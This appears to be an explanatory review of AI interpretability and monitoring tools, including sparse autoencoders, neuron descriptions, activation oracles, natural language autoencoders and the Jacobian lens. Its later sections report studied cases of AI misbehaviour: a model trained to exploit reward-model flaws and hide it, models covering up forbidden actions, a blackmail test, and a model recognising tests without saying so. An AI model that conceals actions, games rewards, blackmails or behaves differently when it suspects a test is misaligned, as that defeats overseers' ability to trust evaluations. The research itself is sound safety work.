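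Newer tools can also give misleading results. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against specific alternatives and report a margin of uncertainty. The simplest alternative is a random network, which has learned nothing. If a tool finds the same "concept" there, the finding reveals little about the trained network.

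### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for. To discover what else a model knows, they have to divide its activations into parts and work out what each part stands for. Neurons are the obvious parts to use, but early attempts to interpret them went badly. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from the 2010s, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to represent several unrelated things.

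The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are spread evenly around a circle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is active, the activations are (1, 0), which score 1 along A and −0.5 along B and C. If the next layer turns negative scores into zero, it recovers A perfectly. When A and B are active together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each score only 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel out and the activations are (0, 0). The packing therefore works only if the features are rarely active at the same time. It also makes the neurons hard to read, because the first neuron responds to all three features.

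If networks do this, researchers need a way to separate the features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It first computes a strength for every feature, f = ReLU(Ex + b), where x is the list of activations, E and b are learned numbers and ReLU turns negative values into zero. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Df + c, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ controls the size of that penalty. In the example above, a good autoencoder given (0.5, 0.87) would compute a strength of 1 for both A and B and 0 for C. People then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Templeton and colleagues found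 the Golden Gate Bridge feature with this method.

The rebuilt activations are never exactly right, and the errors can make the model much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This damage is easy to underestimate from the loss, the usual measure of prediction error, because loss becomes much harder to reduce as a model improves. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is a far bigger setback than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

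Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024 and got mixed results. Nanda and colleagues had expected probes built on the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, but they generally did not. Features were also no better than a simple concept vector at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. However, the autoencoders uncovered things nobody had set out to find, including representations of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for exploring a model, but that someone who already has a concept in mind should collect examples of it and fit a probe. This is sensible advice for most of the questions a tester starts with.

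### The case for reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, including a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from those neurons, and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

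He blames most of the confusion in InceptionV1 on its design and on poor tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in versions he trained with ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data. Smaller versions also kept unrelated things separate, but their neurons were broader. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds of car.

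Cammarata estimates that language models are similar. A neuron in a current language model can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. In a project he had started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The two percentages come from different models and scoring methods, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects better tools and different definitions as well as any change in the networks.

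What counts as one job is partly a matter of choice. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Because the last phrase doesn't contain "iy", someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably call it polysemantic. He calls this spread to related patterns recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most of the remaining untidiness in what neurons respond to. The percentage also depends on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to voyages and steam engines. He warns against relying on the exact number.

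Cammarata and his colleagues published more detailed tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token (a word or part of a word). They asked how many neurons matter at once, whether each neuron has only a few jobs, and whether a short description of a neuron is enough to predict its behaviour.

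For the first test, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts each time the model processed text, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. For the second, they traced which other neurons drove each neuron and which used its output, then grouped these circuits by function. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than their others.

For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which another model used to make predictions. This second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder version, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with the values that the second model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Some texts written using the descriptions also activated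 neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The results are strong evidence that most neurons in this model have descriptions worth reading. The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a description as loose as "American places" might be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from random text. The 73% figure is better evidence because it depends on predicting how strongly the neuron fires at each token, but it covers only strong activations.

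To check how far the findings extend, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues never switched off one expert that is always active. If that expert is counted, their test kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%.

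Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, and an automatic description of the neuron's inputs did not mention "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

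In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons worked better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

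### Why experts still say that people understand very little

The October essay attracted wide attention and sharp disagreement. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three experts' objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said that it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. All three were responding before the November tests appeared, which answer part of Potts's first objection but not his second.

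Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% may be compatible, because they can measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons whose main function people can describe. Explaining how a model reaches its answers also requires knowing which neurons matter for a given input, how strongly each one fires and how later neurons combine their outputs. A layer with 10,000 neurons needs 10,000 descriptions, but it contains about 50 million pairs of neurons that might act together. Cammarata says that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

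Small errors also add up. Suppose that descriptions predict each neuron correctly 95% of the time and that an answer depends on 20 neurons, one after another. If the errors are independent, the descriptions would predict all 20 correctly only about 36% of the time. The largest Gemma 3 model needed far more neurons than that, 286,000 per token. So a person could have a good description of nearly every neuron and still be unable to predict or explain most of what the model does.

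AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* casts doubt on whether a complete explanation of a model could ever be useful to people. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably be far smaller. This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a much weaker one against short explanations of particular behaviours, such as the wrong answers that Goel and colleagues traced largely to one refusal feature.

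### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Many researchers had hoped to explain models completely. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who compared this to turning a compiled computer program back into human-readable source code. They suggested that, if it worked, people might even anticipate the safety problems of models not yet built.

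In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with their own and others' progress, and most existing methods worked poorly on large models, long chains of thought and models that act in complex environments. They had also found it hard to tell whether they were making progress. For months they had built sparse autoencoders that reproduced activations more accurately, without learning whether this helped anyone understand a model. They now test methods on practical tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and try prompting, probes and other simple methods before complicated ones.

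One commenter on the post objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would be useful. The team concedes that this might be true and says its members disagree about the balance. It claims only that too many researchers are drawn to ambitious work, not that such work should stop.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey explains that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components, but now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is urgency, because Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written reasoning may no longer show this. The other reason is that a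 complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while methods that translate activations into ordinary language, including natural language autoencoders, have made more useful progress. They now work well enough for Anthropic to base some of its monitoring on them, though not yet to make them its main defence.

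## Turning activations into words and checking the translation

Researchers have to choose a concept before they can use a probe, and they have to work out what each feature means when they use a sparse autoencoder. Since late 2025, they have also had tools that turn activations directly into words. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, a natural language autoencoder writes a description of it, and the Jacobian lens lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. The results are easy to read even when they are wrong, so they need as much checking as any other evidence.

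### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers trained to answer questions about the original model's activations. They record an activation from the original, insert it at a placeholder in the copy's prompt and ask an ordinary question, such as what language the original model's input is in.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for Claude Haiku 3.5 and three open models on about a million examples. In some, an instruction in the original text determined the right answer. If the instruction was to talk about quantum paradoxes, for instance, the oracle had to work out from the activations that the model would do so. In others, the oracle had to choose between two answers, or give the words just before or after the activation. Training took 10 hours of computing on one high-end chip for a model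 with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion. The researchers could then use the same oracle on fine-tuned versions of its model without retraining it.

This kind of training works only if researchers already have the right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that researchers therefore have to rely on the oracle to generalise from a narrow set of examples to the questions they care about. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings raised or lowered the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, made up a story about someone choosing a memorable brand name. The minimal training recipe probably made both problems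 worse.

An oracle's correct answer may reveal little about the model, because an activation carries a lot of information about the surrounding text. The oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it, as anyone who had read it could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. The paper also reports that oracles give vague and invented answers. Its partial remedies include better training conversations, text the model itself wrote, and activations from several layers and positions at once.

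*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The researchers trained several oracles in the same way, except that the activations came from different versions of the same model. So a concept may be present in the activations even if an oracle doesn't mention it.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders need neither questions nor known answers. Each consists of two language models. The verbaliser, AV, turns an activation h into a text z. The reconstructor, AR, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, train the two together to minimise

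L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖², with h ∼ H and z ∼ AV(· | h).

H is a large collection of activations from one layer, E is an average, and ‖h − AR(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor turns one description into (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If it turns another into (1, 0), the error is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it tries out descriptions and becomes more likely to write the kind that earn a high reward. The reward is the error with a minus sign, so the first description earns a higher reward than the second.

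The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained. They calculate it by dividing L by the error from guessing the average activation every time, then subtracting the result from 1. If L were 0.08 and the guess gave an error of 0.4, the fraction would be 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser could write nonsense syllables and still get a perfect score if the reconstructor had learned to turn them into the right numbers. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

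The researchers therefore start by training both models on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5. They show it snippets of text and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. During later training, a penalty limits how quickly the verbaliser's behaviour changes. The initial training alone brings the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and the full training brings it to 0.6–0.8. But the summaries are one model's guesses about another, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases. A description may sound like an account of a thought because the verbaliser first learned from texts written in that style.

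The descriptions become more informative with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devised five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose as they trained the autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder went from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are better for comparing versions of the tool than for showing that anyone needs it.

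Editing the descriptions gives better evidence. In the couplet from the first section, a line ending in "grab it" leads to "rabbit". The description of Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line kept mentioning a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, then added the difference between them to the model's activation at that point. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

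Adding a vector made from a text about mice might simply make a model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment makes this explanation less convincing. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made it give odd numbers much more often, while adding a random vector had less effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

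### Errors in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several kinds of error and weakness:

- **Invented details.** If a text is about a historical dynasty, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more often right than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims are at least related to the text.
- **No improvement with training.** The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and the quality of the writing declined.
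- **Copying.** Descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. They cannot copy all of it, because they are shorter than most of the texts used in training.
- **Added inferences.** The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. The researchers cannot trace a claim back to a particular part of the activation.
- **Possible gaps.** Some information may be impossible for a model to put into words, such as the trigger for a behaviour that someone has hidden in it.

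They also checked whether the verbaliser was passing information to the reconstructor in a hidden code, through its choice or order of words. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The count of false claims includes only claims about the input, which anyone can check. There is no similar way to check whether a model was "suspicious", so the error rate for claims like that is unknown and could be higher or lower.

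### Auditing a model with a planted motive

One way round this problem is to study a model whose secret is known. In an earlier project, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models (the programs that score a language model's answers during training) share 52 flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide this. In the test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting them.

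Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any of the model's training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on similarly general text revealed individual quirks but not the motive.

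The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the fictional study and may have supplied the explanation from its own memory. That may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it makes the description weaker evidence of what the model was using when it added the chocolate.

The choice of layer also mattered. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, while others that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Agents that could search only the first-stage training documents found the fictional study almost immediately, so the autoencoder gave them no advantage. But it helped agents that had all the training data, because they tended to search the later stages, where the study did not appear. Someone with access to the data should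 probably search all of it before training an autoencoder.

### Reading off the words a state disposes the model to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the words that the model might produce, now or later. The method does not use a second language model to generate text.

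A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry gives the change in one output number for a small change in one input number. For layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

J_ℓ is the average effect of the activations at layer ℓ and position t on the final layer at the same position and every later one, taken over positions and a thousand sample texts. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result and pass it to the model's last step, which scores every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the reading.

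Suppose a layer has two activations. On average, raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the score for "spider" and 1 to the score for "web". Raising the second by 1 adds nothing for "spider" and 3 for "web". Ignoring the rescaling, activations of (3, 0.5) give "spider" a score of 6 and "web" a score of 4.5, so "spider" ranks higher.

The averaging matters because an activation's effect depends on the text. An internal state that represents a spider makes "8" more likely in a question about legs and "spider" more likely in a question about what spins webs. Over a thousand texts, the effects specific to one question mostly average out, leaving the general tendency to say "spider". An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and treats every layer as if it were the last. It works nearly as well in late layers but gives poor readings in earlier ones.

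The lens has entries only for single tokens, so it may miss concepts that take several tokens to name. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and in the last few layers they show little more than the next word.

*Circuits Updates – October 2026* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version, the J++ lens. Some of the positions averaged in the original lens add a lot of noise. The new method groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, it mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. It also changes how the effects are calculated and filters out spurious words. In preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. The new lens is still a single table for each layer, so researchers can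 substitute it for the original without changing anything else.

### Reporting, controlling and reasoning

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the model can report, control and reason with what the lens shows, because the lens would be of limited use if it only predicted what the model was about to say.

To study the model's reports, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "Rugby". They then built concept vectors without using the lens and split each into a part that a few lens vectors could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. So the model's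 reports depend mainly on the small part of its activity that the lens captures.

The model had only partial control over which concepts the lens showed. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the lens showed "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned.

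One test of reasoning used questions with an unstated step. One question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer itself. This suggests that the model used the concept to find the answer, and that the swap didn't work only because the vector for "ant" already contained some of the answer "6".

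The paper compares these results with global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes available to many processes in the brain. It takes no position on whether models have experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* also says the findings do not settle the question.

The lens can show a word that the model is not using. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though the lens had shown "Spanish" in every case. In another experiment, the model broke its lines at about the right width while the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long the lines were, it gave the right number, and numbers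 appeared in the lens. A word's absence from the lens is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

A word can mislead even when it appears for a good reason. In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. A separate method that traces the influence of features showed that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and gave that result more weight. In a similar case, the lens showed "hiding" before any wrong result had come back, because the instructions had described the calculator's output as private. Someone who saw only "deception" and "hiding" might have concluded that the model was planning to deceive the user.

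### How to check a reading

The audit of Opus 4.6 before its release also included one of Anthropic's safety tests, in which the model discovers that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning in the published transcript did not mention a test. But a description of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that is accurate, the model's good behaviour may be weaker evidence of how it would act outside a test. Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed this, but there are four ways to check the description.

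A claim that **appears at several positions** in a text is more likely to be true than one that appears once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and had another model judge whether each one referred to a test. The model's judgements matched the researchers' own on 97% of 186 descriptions. They counted a response as showing awareness of a test if at least one of its 50 descriptions was judged to refer to one.

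This rule catches faint signs but also produces more false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, the rule would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. The researchers therefore ran the same procedure on ordinary use of Claude's coding tool, where it flagged 2 of 50 conversations, both about designing tests. This baseline is rough, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never said that it was being tested. Given the rough baseline, a rate only just above 5% is very weak evidence that the model suspected a test.

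**Varying the prompt is one way to check a reading.** If the reading reflects a suspicion of being tested, a more realistic prompt should weaken the reading. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences were small enough to be chance.

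**A translation should be checked with a second method** that is unlikely to make the same mistakes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an activation oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or in deployment" (ordinary use), then repeats the question with the options reversed, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. Suppose "evaluation" scores 1.0 higher than "deployment" when it comes last, but 0.6 lower when it comes first. Its average lead is only 0.2, so most of the apparent belief came from the order of the words.

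The Jacobian lens offers some independent support. In the blackmail test, it showed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the prompt. Because Sonnet 4.5 is a different model, this makes the interpretation of Opus 4.6's activations more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Asking Opus 4.6 afterwards whether it had been in a test would be easier, but the model might notice clues in hindsight that it had missed at the time, and it might not answer honestly.

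To test the descriptions by intervention, the researchers took a vector representing the concept of being tested and added it to Opus 4.6's activations in some runs and subtracted it in others. In all six evaluations they tried, the model's measured awareness of being tested rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. This is good evidence that the descriptions respond to something in the model, but it doesn't show that the model's behaviour depends on that something.

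The best published evidence for that again comes from Sonnet 4.5. Researchers removed the lens vectors for 28 words and fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still refused on ethical grounds in most cases, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

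Together, the checks support the claim that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognises a test without saying so, and does so more often in some evaluations than in others, but they don't support an exact figure. Sampling a different number of positions would have given a different rate, and a measured rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

The blackmail test also revealed a serious failure. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the model's responses than in the autoencoder's descriptions. This is partly because the descriptions covered only 50 positions in a response thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even at positions right next to the words that expressed it.

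### Use in monitoring

The computation these tools require limits how much of a model's activity they can cover. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to go much beyond that length. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, not counting the head start. Reading an activation with the Jacobian lens takes little more than a multiplication, so it would be sensible to scan everything with a lens or a probe and use the autoencoder only on passages that look suspicious.

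The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

Lindsey argues that as models write down less of their reasoning, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations. For now, the errors in the readings are a good reason not to rely on these tools alone. People can check a false alarm with the four steps above, but they will not check a response that raised no alarm. In the blackmail test, the autoencoder missed suspicions that the model had put in writing.

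## Tracing when and how a new ability appears in training

The methods described so far examine a model at one moment. To find out when an ability appeared and what changed inside the model, researchers compare models of different sizes, or checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during its training. Suppose the scores on a test stay near zero and then shoot up. An investigator can take five steps:

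1. Check whether the scoring could have produced the jump by itself.
2. Score the same answers with a finer measure, one that gives credit for partly right answers, and plot the results.
3. Examine checkpoints from before, during and after the jump, and measure what their activations contain.
4. Find the mechanism behind the ability and confirm it with interventions.
5. Track the mechanism in new training runs and test whether its growth predicts when the ability will appear.

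The first two steps require only the model's outputs. The fifth step requires many training runs, so researchers have mostly done it for simple abilities in small networks.

### Checking the measure

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted either jump. Another test asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change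 of design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the researchers' choice of scoring had created such jumps. Many tests use exact match, which gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

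| Accuracy per token | Exact-match rate | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the exact-match rate on ten-token answers rises more than fivefold. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets half the tokens right would answer about one question in 1,000 correctly, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to lack the ability.

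Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but the formula's predictions held up when they tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct each one, the jumps became smooth curves. With extra test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The same reasoning makes the three-digit addition scores in the first section (1%, 8% and 80%) less dramatic. If every answer had three independent digits, the accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%, and the last increase is between two models that differ 13-fold in parameter count.

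Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the jumps that others had reported in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps involved exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. The scoring could therefore have caused most of the jumps, though each would have to be rescored to be sure. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

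### Jumps that a finer measure does not remove

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match might hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models gave to the right answers rose with model size, while their scores stayed near chance. But they noted that this does not explain why the scores then jump or at what size. All-or-nothing scoring can be the right choice. An account number with one wrong digit is useless, so a jump in exact match is a real change for someone who needs the number, even if nothing sudden happened inside the model.

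Some jumps also remain when researchers measure performance differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams and scored them by accuracy, the probability given to the correct option, and squared error. All three improved only after the model's loss in pre-training (the long first stage, in which it learns to predict text) fell below a certain level.

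Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that whether a model gains an ability depends partly on luck. A number called the seed determines the random weights a model starts training with. The researchers trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds on sums with up to 35 digits, then tested them on sums with 40. At many sizes, the models formed two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size, as is usual, might see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

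The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any token. They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies of the model, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer in each, and trained the copies on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others scored near zero. With a model three times as large, all the copies learned the format. The copies of each model shared most of their starting weights, so they are only a rough stand-in for independent training runs.

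The results partly support both sides of the dispute. A single model may really acquire an ability all at once, but the model size at which this happens isn't fixed. Tiny differences at the start of training can change the outcome. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding that changing one initial weight by about 0.0000000001 can matter as much as choosing all the weights afresh.

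### AlphaZero's chess knowledge at successive checkpoints

Once a finer measure has confirmed a change, the next step is to look for it in the activations at different checkpoints. AlphaZero suits this method because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and people already had names for much of what it might learn. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) followed its neural network through a million training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

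The researchers needed concepts that a program could calculate for any position. They took some from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for concepts such as king safety, and wrote 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. They then drew positions from 100,000 human games and trained linear probes, usually with 100,000 positions, to estimate each concept from the network's activations. They used a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint, so they could see which concepts the network represented, in which layers and at what point in training.

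Three comparisons helped to interpret the results. Probes trained on the raw board position showed how much could be calculated without the network, and probes of the network before training showed how much random weights could contribute. Probes trained on random labels scored zero. For many concepts, probes of the network during training did little better than the first two comparisons until about 32,000 steps, when their accuracy began to rise quickly.

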